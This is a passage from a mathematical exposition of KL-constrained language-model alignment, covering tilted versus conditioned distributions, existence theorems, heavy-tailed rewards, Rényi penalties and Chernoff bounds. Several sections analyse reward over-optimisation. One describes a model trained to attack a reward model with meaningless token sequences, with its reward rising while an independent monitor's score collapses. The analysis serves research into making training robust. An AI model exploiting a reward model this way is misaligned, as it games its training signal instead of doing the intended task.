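$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_\lambda)+\Lambda(\lambda)\le\Delta+\Lambda(\lambda)=\lambda m.$$

No distribution within the budget has an average above $m$, and only the tilt reaches it. For the penalty, setting $\lambda=1/\beta$ and multiplying the identity by $\beta$ gives

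$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\beta\,\Lambda(1/\beta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_{1/\beta}).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $Q$, so the maximiser is $Q_{1/\beta}$. Any other $Q$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $Q_{1/\beta}$. Textbooks usually find the same maximiser with Lagrange multipliers, setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero.

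The table converts between the settings for the three-output example. Any one column determines the others.

| Average reward | KL budget (nats) | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.76 | 0.068 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.00 | 0.236 | 0.896 | 1.12 |
| 1.59 | 1.061 | 2 | 0.5 |

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if a model stays within the budget and its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, its divergence from the tilt is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. In the third row, a model that stays within the budget of 0.236 nats and whose average reward is at least 0.95 diverges from $Q_\lambda$ by at most 0.045 nats. Any method that gets close to the best trade-off between reward and divergence must therefore produce nearly the tilted distribution. For the same shortfall in reward, the guarantee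 weakens as $\lambda$ grows.

### Calibrating a pass-or-fail reward

When the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, every quantity has a simple formula. Let $p$ be the success rate under the reference model. Then $\Lambda(\lambda)=\log(1-p+pe^{\lambda})$, and the success rate under the tilt satisfies

$$\frac{m}{1-m}=e^{\lambda}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Tilting multiplies the odds of success by $e^\lambda$. The strength needed for a target rate $m$ is therefore

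$$\lambda=\log\frac{m}{1-m}+\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Suppose the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and the target is 90%. The odds of success must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so $\lambda=\log 81\approx4.394$ and $\beta\approx0.228$. The log-moment function at this $\lambda$ is $\log 9\approx2.197$, and the relative entropy from the reference model is $0.9\times4.394-2.197\approx1.76$ nats.

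The MIT OpenCourseWare notes relate this relative entropy to the probability that $n$ independent draws from $P$ average at least $m$. That probability is at most $e^{-n(\lambda m-\Lambda(\lambda))}$, and for large $n$ no faster exponential rate is possible. The proof uses the relative entropy of conditioning, applied to a whole batch instead of a single output. For ten attempts at a 10% success rate, the bound on the chance of nine or more successes is about one in 43 million, and the exact chance is about one in 110 million.

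The same target requires a very different $\beta$ when the reference model is stronger. Dymetman's paper on binary rewards shows this with reference rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. The table adds two weaker models, and its last column keeps $\beta$ at the value that meets the target for the 10% model.

| Success rate under $P$ | $\lambda$ for a 90% target | $\beta$ for a 90% target | Cost of the target (nats) | Success rate if $\beta=0.228$ |
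|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.10 | 0.110 | 5.89 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 6.79 | 0.147 | 3.82 | 45% |
| 10% | 4.39 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 90% |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 98.8% |
| 90% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 99.9% |

A researcher who compares several reference models at one value of $\beta$ therefore gives each a different target. Dymetman recommends choosing the success rate instead, because "90% of outputs should pass" means the same thing for every model. Converting that rate to $\beta$ requires an estimate of $p$, which the researcher can get from a batch of reference outputs. An error in the estimate changes the success rate achieved. For example, a developer who believes that $p$ is 20% when it is 10% would choose $\lambda=\log36$ and get a success rate of 80% instead of 90%.

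The formula also helps in judging published KL penalties. Kruszewski and colleagues include a comparison method with a penalty they call strong, $\beta=0.1$. With a pass-or-fail reward, this means $\lambda=10$, which multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000. The exact optimum would therefore raise a 0.1% reference success rate to 96%. The model trained with this penalty improved on fewer problems than the one trained without it, so it was probably still far from this optimum.

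### One tilt strength for many prompts

Developers often apply a single mean constraint across all the prompts a deployed model answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the standard form from Safe RLHF, which trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm. This constraint limits the expected cost, averaged over both the prompts in a dataset and the model's responses to them.

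Suppose the distribution of prompts is fixed. For a prompt $s$, let $\mathrm{KL}_s$ be the divergence between the two models' responses and $\Lambda_s$ the log-moment function. The identity holds on each prompt, and averaging it over prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{KL}_s(Q\Vert P)]=\mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{KL}_s(Q\Vert Q_\lambda)]+\lambda m-\mathbb{E}_s[\Lambda_s(\lambda)].$$

By the same argument, the closest model tilts the responses to every prompt with a single $\lambda$ but normalises them separately for each prompt. This $\lambda$ is the value at which the average of $\Lambda_s'(\lambda)$ over prompts equals $m$.

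The separate normalisation matters because users choose the prompts. If a developer could also change the mix of prompts, the closest joint distribution would multiply each prompt's frequency by a factor proportional to $e^{\Lambda_s(\lambda)}$, meeting the target partly by making easier prompts more common.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the shared multiplier to maximise helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, subject to limits on average safety. Earlier methods alternate between updating the model and updating the multipliers, which takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. Huang and colleagues show that the best multipliers minimise a convex function, $\beta$ times a prompt-averaged log-moment function. They can estimate this function from stored responses before training, and then train the model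 only once. In one illustration they used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

A shared $\lambda$ raises reward where doing so adds the least relative entropy. Suppose the reference model succeeds 50% of the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, and the target is an overall success rate of 60%. We can require 60% on every prompt, or pool the prompts and require 60% only on average.

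| Constraint | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | $\lambda$ | Average cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every prompt | 60% | 60% | 0.41 on easy, 5.00 on hard | 1.06 |
| 60% on average | 96.8% | 23.2% | 3.40 on both | 0.54 |

Pooling halves the relative entropy, but the model still fails more than three-quarters of the time on hard prompts, because its success on easy prompts raises the average enough to meet the requirement. This may be a good tradeoff if a prompt's difficulty is unrelated to its importance, but it is a bad one if the hard prompts are the dangerous ones.

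Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the expected constraint even though half of its responses are unsafe. They also tested a language model whose average cost was already below zero although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under the expected constraint did not make it safer, because the constraint already held.

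Their alternative replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so that a very safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. The average of this quantity is zero only if no response is unsafe, so requiring a zero average is another way to write a floor as a mean constraint. Training on this quantity reduced the number of unsafe responses in the same experiment. A separate mean constraint on each prompt would have been weaker, because it prevents one prompt from compensating for another but still allows safe responses to a prompt to offset unsafe responses to the same prompt.

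Other researchers have proposed requirements stricter than an average but looser than a floor on every sample. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions HC-RLHF, which replaces the constraint on the expected value with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average.

### Impossible prompts

A floor must hold on each prompt separately, so a single prompt with no passing response makes the whole constraint infeasible. A constraint on the pooled mean can still be feasible when there are such prompts. If 5% of prompts are impossible, an overall success rate of 90% is achievable with a rate of 94.7% on the others. The target becomes infeasible only when it exceeds 95%.

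Anyone who trains toward a floor on a large set of prompts therefore has to deal with impossible prompts first. Kruszewski and colleagues used a training set of 10,000 Lean problems that earlier researchers had filtered to include only solvable ones. They also estimated the reference model's pass rate on each problem during training and never let the estimate fall below one in 10,000. Without this limit, a problem with no successes among its samples would have an estimated pass rate of zero, which would leave the conditioned distribution undefined.

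### When the three settings stop being equivalent

A target mean, a KL budget and a penalty coefficient are equivalent for one prompt, or for averages over a fixed set of prompts, but not when a developer applies the same number to each prompt separately. Setting the same target mean on every prompt requires a different $\lambda$ for each, as in the 60% example. Setting the same KL budget on every prompt, as in Yang and colleagues' definition of the problem, generally also requires different values of $\lambda$. Using a single $\beta$ fixes $\lambda$ but lets both the average reward and the divergence vary across prompts. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, derives the resulting average reward for each prompt.

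With $\beta=0.228$ and a pass-or-fail reward, the divergence is 0.10 nats on a prompt with a 90% reference success rate, 1.76 nats at 10% and 0.25 nats at 0.1%. A fixed penalty therefore changes the model most on prompts of intermediate difficulty. It changes the model little on the easiest prompts, because the average reward there can barely rise, and on the hardest, because the penalty for raising the success rate further would outweigh the added reward.

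A pooled average also depends on the mix of prompts. In the 60% example, if hard prompts rise from 50% to 80% of traffic, the same model's overall success rate falls to 38%, though its responses to each prompt are no worse. Constraints that hold on every prompt still hold when the mix changes.

Learned reward models can also make an absolute target, such as "an average score of 5", ambiguous. They usually learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, which reveal differences in score but not the overall level. Adding 3 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 2 on another would fit the choices equally well. Such shifts change what an absolute target or floor requires, but they don't affect the tilt at a given $\lambda$, since normalising on each prompt removes them. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem for averages by requiring an improvement over the reference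 model's average on the same prompts, so that any shift changes both averages equally and cancels.

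## Checking that a closest distribution exists

The proof for the tilted distribution assumed that some tilt has the required average reward. If the reward has no upper limit, there may be no such tilt, and then no distribution is closest, because for every distribution that meets the requirement, another meets it and is closer. If a developer sets a target average for such a reward, a training run can drift toward strange models as it improves its score.

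### Csiszár's existence theorem

Csiszár proved that a convex set of distributions has a member closest to $P$ if at least one member has finite divergence from $P$ and the set is closed in total variation. Closed means that when a sequence of members converges in total variation distance, its limit is also a member.

The proof takes a sequence of members $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ whose divergences from $P$ approach the infimum, the greatest lower bound on such divergences over the set. Let $M$ be the even mixture of two late members, $Q_j$ and $Q_k$. By the parallelogram identity that earlier ruled out ties, the divergences of $Q_j$ and $Q_k$ from $P$ add up to twice the divergence of $M$ from $P$, plus the divergences of $Q_j$ and $Q_k$ from $M$. This total is close to twice the infimum, and twice the divergence of $M$ from $P$ is at least twice the infimum because $M$ is in the set, so the divergences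 from $M$ shrink to zero. Total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so late members are also close to each other in total variation, and the sequence converges to some distribution $Q^*$. The divergence of $Q^*$ from $P$ is at most the limit of the members' divergences from $P$, which is the infimum. If the set is closed, $Q^*$ is a member and therefore the closest one.

Only the last step uses closedness, so for every convex set with a member at finite divergence, all minimising sequences converge to the same limit $Q^*$. Csiszár later named this limit the generalised I-projection in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). It equals the ordinary I-projection whenever that exists, as *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) notes, but it may lie outside the constraint set.

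A floor constraint gives a closed set, because if every model in a convergent sequence gives failing outputs probability zero, so does the limit. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier proof that $P_t$ is the closest distribution whenever $p_t$ is positive.

A mean constraint gives a closed set if the reward is bounded. When rewards span a range of width $w$, two distributions at total variation distance $d$ have average rewards at most $wd$ apart, so if distributions converge, their averages do too. This fails for an unbounded reward. Suppose the $n$th distribution mixes $P$ with a share $1/n$ of outputs whose average reward is $n$ points higher than that of $P$. Each mixture has an average one point above that of $P$, but its distance from $P$ is at most $1/n$. The mixtures therefore converge to $P$, which does not have the higher average, so the set of distributions with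 that average is not closed.

An upper bound on the average of a nonnegative cost gives a closed set, even if the cost is unbounded, because the average can drop in the limit in this way but cannot rise. The difficulty arises when a developer asks for a high average of a quantity with no maximum.

### A condition for unbounded rewards

Csiszár's condition for unbounded rewards is that the values of $\lambda$ at which the log-moment function $\Lambda(\lambda)$ is finite form an open set, one that does not include its endpoints. A closest distribution then exists for every average strictly between the lowest and highest rewards that $P$ can produce, and it is a tilt.

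With a single reward, the slope of $\Lambda$ explains why, because it is the average reward under the tilt. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the upper end of the interval on which $\Lambda$ is finite. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is infinite, the averages rise toward the highest reward. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is finite but not in the interval, $\Lambda$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches it. Since this happens over a finite distance, the slope must also grow without limit, so the tilts reach every average. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is finite and in the interval, the slope may stop at a finite value, and then no tilt has a higher average.

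Three reward distributions show the possible outcomes.

| Density of the reward under $P$ | Reference average | $\Lambda$ is finite for | Highest average of any tilt | Infimum of the cost of averaging 20 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-x}$, $x\ge0$ | 1 | $\lambda<1$ | no limit | 16.0, attained |
| proportional to $e^{-x}(1+x)^{-3}$, $x\ge0$ | 0.354 | $\lambda\le1$ | 1 | 19.5, not attained |
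| $2x^{-3}$, $x\ge1$ | 2 | $\lambda\le0$ | 2 | 0, not attained |

For the exponential reward in the first row, the tilt is another exponential distribution, with average $1/(1-\lambda)$. The average is $m$ when $\lambda=1-1/m$, and the relative entropy of the tilt with respect to the original distribution is then $m-1-\log m$ nats. Doubling the average from 1 to 2 gives a relative entropy of 0.307 nats.

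### The boundary case

The reward in the second row has a slightly lighter tail than the exponential, but unlike the exponential, it cannot be tilted to an average above 1. At $\lambda=1$ the tilt cancels the factor $e^{-x}$ and leaves the density $2(1+x)^{-3}$, which has an average of 1. For any larger $\lambda$ the tilted density grows without bound as $x$ increases, so it cannot be normalised.

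Suppose the target is 3. The log-moment function at $\lambda=1$ is 0.517, so the identity from the previous section says that every $Q$ with an average of 3 satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_1)+3-0.517.$$

The relative entropy is at least 2.483 nats, with equality only if $Q=Q_1$. But $Q_1$ has an average of 1, so no distribution with the required average attains the bound, though some come very close. If 99.9% of outputs come from $Q_1$ and 0.1% from the part of $Q_1$ above 1,000, the average is 3 and the relative entropy exceeds the bound by only 0.006 nats. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the share to one in a million reduces the excess to 0.000013 nats. These mixtures converge to $Q_1$, which is therefore the generalised I-projection.

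Léonard (2007), in *Entropic Projections and Dominating Points*, analyzes a similar example, due to Csiszár, with density proportional to $e^{-x}/(1+x^3)$. In that example too, tilting cannot raise the average above 1. Léonard enlarges the problem so that part of the reward can lie "at infinity", outside any ordinary distribution, and shows that the infimum is then a sum of two terms. In the example above, $Q_1$ contributes 0.483 nats, and the two missing points of reward contribute the other 2 nats, at $\lambda_{\max}=1$ nat per point.

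The generalised projection also describes the typical output of a selected batch. Suppose a developer draws large batches from $P$ and keeps only those with an average score of at least 3. By the limit theorem in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem*, a single output from a kept batch has nearly the distribution $Q_1$, so most outputs look like samples from a model with an average score of 1. A few enormous scores raise the batch's average to at least 3.

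Csiszár's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the exponent in the density is $-2$ instead of $-3$, $\Lambda$ is still finite at $\lambda=1$, so the set of permitted values of $\lambda$ is again not open. But the tilt at $\lambda=1$ has an infinite average, so weaker tilts reach every finite target.

### A Pareto reward

For the reward in the third row, the probability of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-2}$. The log-moment function is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so no tilt has an average reward above the reference average of 2.

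Suppose the target average score is 20. Under $P$, outputs that score at least $s$ have an average score of $2s$, so a mixture that draws a share $9/(s-1)$ of outputs from $P_s$ and the rest from $P$ has an average of exactly 20. The relative entropy of $P_s$ with respect to $P$ is $2\log s$. Because relative entropy is convex, the mixture's relative entropy with respect to $P$ is at most $\frac{9}{s-1}\cdot 2\log s$.

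| Threshold $s$ | Share of outputs from $P_s$ | Upper bound on cost (nats) | Exact cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.124 | 0.073 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009% | 0.00025 | 0.00014 |

All the rows have the same average. The first row is the conditioned distribution with a floor at 10, so all its outputs score at least 10. In the last row, more than 99.999% of outputs come from the unchanged reference model, and half of that model's outputs score below 1.42.

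The divergence from $P$ falls toward zero as $s$ grows. Only $P$ itself has zero divergence from $P$, and its average is 2, so no distribution attains the infimum. The generalised projection is the reference model $P$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is zero, so raising the required average by 18 points, from 2 to 20, does not increase the infimum. A developer who wants a model that averages 20 can therefore find one arbitrarily close to the reference model in relative entropy.

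Dey and Juneja (2012), in *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, found the same failure in portfolio modelling. Analysts start from a model of asset returns and look for the closest one that matches an expert's view, such as a higher average return. Returns often have heavy tails. Dey and Juneja show that if returns follow a Pareto distribution, no tilt can match a view that raises the average, so the usual method for combining the model with the view has no solution.

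### The general result for heavy and light tails

The Pareto reward is one case of a theorem by Kwa and colleagues. They proved that for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average under $P$, there are distributions with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from $P$.

Their construction gives outputs that score above $s$ a total probability of $c/s$, and keeps the relative odds within that group and within the rest. Each output in the group scores more than $s$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average. The cost is at most about

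$$\frac{c}{s}\,\log\frac{1}{P(r>s)}.$$

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $s$, so the relative entropy goes to zero. For the Pareto reward, for example, the logarithm is $2\log s$. For the exponential reward the logarithm is $s$, so the relative entropy stays near $c$ nats however large $s$ is.

For light tails, where a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward, their theorem adds that the average returns to that of the reference model as the divergence goes to zero. The printed proof uses Lagrange multipliers to find the minimiser, which assumes that one exists, and the boundary case shows that it may not. A direct argument avoids the assumption. For any positive $\lambda$ at which $\Lambda$ is finite, the identity gives

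$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\Lambda(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

With the exponential reward, the highest average is 3.15 within a budget of 1 nat and 1.15 within a budget of 0.01 nats. With a heavy-tailed reward, no positive $\lambda$ is available, so the argument gives no limit on the average.

The problem remains when a language model generates text one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues show that if the model's reward is heavy-tailed, some choice of next-token probabilities reproduces the same construction over complete responses.

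The failure also affects developers who set a penalty coefficient $\beta$ instead of a target. The best achievable value of average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence is $\beta\Lambda(1/\beta)$. For a heavy-tailed reward, this is infinite for every $\beta$, so no penalty is strong enough to make it finite. For the exponential reward, it is finite only if $\beta$ is above 1. In the boundary case, it is finite for $\beta$ of 1 or more, and the optimum at $\beta=1$ is $Q_1$. A KL budget above 0.483 nats has no optimum in the boundary case, although the average reward it allows is bounded.

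### Finite sets of outputs

A real language model has only finitely many possible outputs, so its reward is bounded and a closest distribution exists for any average reward up to the maximum. That distribution may still be one that no developer would want.

If the reference model's Pareto reward has a cap, the closest distribution with an average reward of 20 is now an exponential tilt.

| Largest possible reward | Tilt strength $\lambda$ | Cost of averaging 20 (nats) |
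|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.092 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000019 | 0.00032 |

With a cap of one million, about one output in 52,000 scores above half a million, and these outputs contribute 18 of the 20 points of the mean score. The rest of the distribution is almost identical to the reference model's. Dey and Juneja prove that as the cap on a Pareto distribution rises, both the tilt strength and the relative entropy go to zero, and they regard such solutions as unrepresentative for many applications.

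When a developer estimates $\lambda$ from a batch of reference outputs, the highest score in the batch also acts as a cap. Among 10,000 draws of the uncapped Pareto reward, the highest is typically around 120, and among a million it is around 1,200. The estimated $\lambda$ for a target average of 20 therefore keeps falling as the batch grows. For an exponential reward and a target average of 2, the estimate settles near 0.5.

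An estimate that keeps falling toward zero suggests a problem with the target, but a target can also be unsound when the estimate settles. In the boundary case, the estimate would settle near 1 even for targets that no tilt can reach. A more direct check is to calculate how much of the reweighted average comes from the few highest-scoring outputs. If they supply most of it, the solution depends on extremes that the batch has barely sampled.

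### Bounding the reward

The simplest remedy is to clip the reward, replacing every score above some level with that level. The reward is then bounded, so the closest distribution exists. But the clipping level largely determines the result. For the Pareto reward, the minimum relative entropy needed for an average clipped score of 20 is 0.15 nats with clipping at 1,000 and 1.13 nats at 100.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the failure, but that clipping can make the reward a worse measure of what the developer wants. Their example is a stock-trading agent whose true objective is profit, which has heavy tails. If its rewards are clipped, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Clipping does less harm when the reward is already a stand-in for something else. Researchers training agents on Atari games routinely clip changes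 in score to between −1 and 1.

A transformation that keeps the order of the scores can also lighten the tail. The logarithm of the Pareto reward has an exponential distribution, so every average of the logarithm above the reference average is attainable. The tilt then multiplies each probability by $r^\lambda$, where $r$ is the original reward and $\lambda$ is below 2. The developer has to accept that raising the reward from 10 to 100 now counts as much as raising it from 100 to 1,000.

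### Constraining a Rényi divergence

Another remedy is to keep the reward and replace relative entropy with a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ above 1, which penalizes large density ratios on rare outputs much more heavily.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the distribution with the highest average reward within a Rényi budget. It is a truncated power of the reward:

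$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\;\propto\;\bigl(r(x)-c\bigr)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values are replaced by zero, so outputs that score below the threshold $c$ get probability zero. The budget determines $c$. If the budget is large enough to restrict the model to its highest-scoring outputs, the optimum is the reference model conditioned on those outputs.

The formula comes from a separate trade-off at each output. Raising the density ratio $q$ at an output adds reward in proportion to $r-c$, where $c$ accounts for the probability taken from other outputs. It also raises the average of $q^\alpha$ at a rate proportional to $q^{\alpha-1}$. Where $r>c$, setting the two rates equal makes $q$ proportional to $(r-c)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. Where $r<c$, raising $q$ reduces reward and still raises the average, so the best $q$ is zero. As $\alpha$ grows, the exponent $1/(\alpha-1)$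 approaches zero and $q$ becomes constant above the threshold $c$, as in a conditioned distribution.

The same formula gives the distribution with the smallest divergence for a given average. When the reward is Pareto, the average is 20 and the divergence has order 3, the threshold is 5 and the density ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{r-5}$. The table compares this distribution with others that average 20.

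| Distribution | Relative entropy (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 3 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Order-3 optimum | 3.46 | 4.01 |
| Floor at 10 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Mixture with $s=1{,}000$ | 0.073 | 6.75 |
| Mixture with $s=1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.00014 | 10.2 |

The two measures rank the distributions in opposite orders, apart from the optimum and the floor. Concentrating the extra reward in rarer and larger scores increases the mixture's value under the order-3 measure.

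The order has to suit the tail. Zhang and colleagues' formula requires the average of $|r|^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ under $P$ to be finite. For this Pareto reward, that means an order above 2. At order 2 or below, the cost of averaging 20 again has an infimum of zero that no distribution attains. When the condition holds and the reward is never negative, Hölder's inequality limits the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\le\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[r^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\bigr]\Bigr)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\,e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(Q\Vert P)/\alpha}.$$

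Limiting the Rényi divergence of order 3 to 1 nat keeps the average Pareto reward at or below 4.91, but limiting the relative entropy to 1 nat puts no upper bound on the average.

In 2012, Dey and Juneja proposed an equivalent divergence, with a solution formula that keeps every output. For a positive reward, the solution's density ratio is proportional to $(1+(\alpha-1)\lambda r)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ with $\lambda\ge0$. This formula can reach only moderate targets for the average reward. For example, if the logarithm of the reward is normal with variance 1, an order-2 solution of this form raises the average by a factor of less than $e\approx2.7$. Higher targets require dropping low-scoring outputs, which the truncated formula allows.

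Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average reward for tails of the form $e^{-x^\theta}$, up to constants. These tails are heavy when $\theta$ is below 1, but still lighter than any Pareto tail. The bound includes a constant that remains as the budget shrinks to zero, so it rules out unlimited gains in reward but does not show that a small budget permits only a small change.

### Experiments with Rényi penalties

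Zhang and colleagues compared the two divergences in training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on dialogue, then trained it with GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt (here, four). A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on human preference data, supplied the training reward. A stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored the outputs for evaluation only. Each run used up to 1,500 steps on a set of 50,000 prompts, and they evaluated the model on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

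The training objective was the reward minus a divergence penalty with a coefficient of 1. The order of the divergence ranged from 1, which gives relative entropy, to 10. Ordinary reward models appear to have light tails on typical text, so the researchers made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each standardised score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of the responses stays the same.

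When these stretched scores replaced the original ones, the training reward in the relative-entropy runs generally kept increasing as the model moved away from the reference, but the evaluator's score peaked and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, the evaluator's score typically rose and levelled off. The paper presents these results as curves without final scores, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

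It reports that with a power of 8, the average of $e^{-0.4r}$ in the relative-entropy run was 5.77 million, compared with 1.80 for the original scores. Because the exponent is negative, this average measures the lower tail, whereas the theory concerns the upper tail. The transformation stretches both tails, so the upper tail probably became heavier as well.

In another experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model's weaknesses. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 prompts to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with raw token sequences that need not be meaningful text. They compared relative entropy with orders 2 and 4, and used a separate reward model to monitor the decoded text. Under relative entropy, the attacked model's reward kept rising while the monitor's score rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and then stabilised.

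These results support using Rényi penalties when extreme scores dominate training, but some of the added stability may simply come from a stronger penalty. Rényi divergence of order 2 or above is never smaller than relative entropy, so with a coefficient of 1 it penalises the same change at least as strongly. A developer could also strengthen the penalty by raising the coefficient on relative entropy. Separating the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of its form would require runs matched on how far the model moved or how much training reward it gained.

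A further check added heavy-tailed Weibull noise to the rewards. The evaluator's score again rose and levelled off in the reported runs, which used Rényi penalties of orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. These runs show that Rényi-penalised training tolerates this noise, but none used a relative-entropy penalty, so they do not show whether training with that penalty would have failed.

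## Comparing the tails and the divergence on equal terms

To compare the conditioned and tilted distributions fairly, we have to hold something equal, and there are three reasonable choices. We can set the required average equal to the floor, comparing "every output scores at least 3" with "outputs average 3". We can also give both distributions the same average reward, or the same relative entropy from the reference model. The tilted distribution has lower relative entropy in the first two comparisons and a higher average reward in the third. But in all three, many of its outputs fall below the floor, and if the reward has no upper limit, it also produces many more extremely high scores than the conditioned distribution.

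The main example is an exponential reward with upper tail $e^{-u}$, which averages 1 under $P$, and a threshold of 3. About 5% of reference outputs reach this threshold, so the divergence of $P_t$ from $P$ is 3 nats. Among these outputs, the excess over 3 is also exponential with average 1, so the reward averages 4 under $P_t$. As in the previous section, the reward is also exponential under the tilt with average reward $m$, whose divergence from $P$ is $m-1-\log m$ nats.

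### An average equal to the floor

If no output scores below $t$, the average is at least $t$. $P_t$ is therefore one of the distributions that average at least $t$. When $t$ is above the reference average, the closest of these to $P$ is the tilt with average $t$, if there is one. This tilt cannot cost more than $P_t$:

$$\lambda t-\Lambda(\lambda)\;\le\;-\log p_t .$$

Taking exponentials gives $p_t\le e^{\Lambda(\lambda)-\lambda t}$, which is Chernoff's bound, a standard upper limit on the probability of a high score. The usual proof does not use projections. Since $e^{\lambda(r-t)}$ is at least 1 for a passing output and positive for a failing one, its average under $P$ is at least $p_t$. That average is $e^{\Lambda(\lambda)-\lambda t}$, and the bound uses the $\lambda$ that minimizes it.

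In *Chernoff's bound forms*, Grendar and Grendar rewrite the bound as one divided by the tilt's density ratio at a score of exactly $t$. Conditioning makes an output with that score more likely by a factor of $1/p_t$, so the bound implies that the tilt with average $t$ makes it more likely by at most this factor. In the example, the factors are 20.1 for conditioning and 2.46 for the tilt.

The inequality holds even when no tilt has average $t$. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, proves that the largest value of $\lambda t-\Lambda(\lambda)$ over $\lambda\ge0$ always equals the infimum of the relative entropy over distributions that average at least $t$. For a heavy-tailed reward this infimum is zero, and Chernoff's bound reduces to $p_t\le1$. *Type-II Error Bounds for Test Supermartingales from Lower-Tail Hypotheses* (2026) uses a similar equality to show that the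 exponent in its own Chernoff-type bound is exactly the smallest relative entropy compatible with its constraint on an average.

In the example, the tilt with average 3 has $\lambda=2/3$, and its divergence from the base distribution is 0.90 nats, less than a third of the divergence of $P_t$. Chernoff's bound gives an upper limit of 41% on the base probability of reaching the floor, while the true value is 5%.

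### Where the difference comes from

The exact difference follows from the identity behind the tilted distribution, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\Lambda(\lambda)$. Setting $Q=P_t$ and subtracting the cost of the tilt with average $t$ gives

$$-\log p_t-\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\Vert P)=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert Q_\lambda)+\lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[r\mid r\ge t]-t\bigr).$$

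Both terms on the right are nonnegative when $t$ is at or above the reference average. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026) describes Chernoff's bound as an exact identity with its nonnegative terms dropped. For a single output, the dropped terms are these two.

The second term measures the overshoot. $P_t$ averages more than $t$, and the extra reward is worth $\lambda$ nats per point. The first term splits further, by the identity from the section on floors:

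$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert Q_\lambda)=-\log Q_\lambda(r\ge t)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_t\,\Vert\,Q_\lambda(\cdot\mid r\ge t)\bigr).$$

The first term on the right reflects the tilted outputs that fail, and the second reflects the different spread of scores among those that pass. In the example, the total difference is 2.10 nats. Failures account for 1.00 of this, since only 37% of tilted outputs reach the threshold of 3. The spread of passing scores accounts for 0.43, and the overshoot for 0.67.

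The difference does not always grow as the floor rises. Grendar and Grendar use a reward with whole-number scores from 1 to 8 and an average of 3.19. The divergences below are calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities and bounds they report.

| Floor | Reference outputs that pass | Cost of $P_t$ (nats) | Cost of the tilt that averages the floor value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
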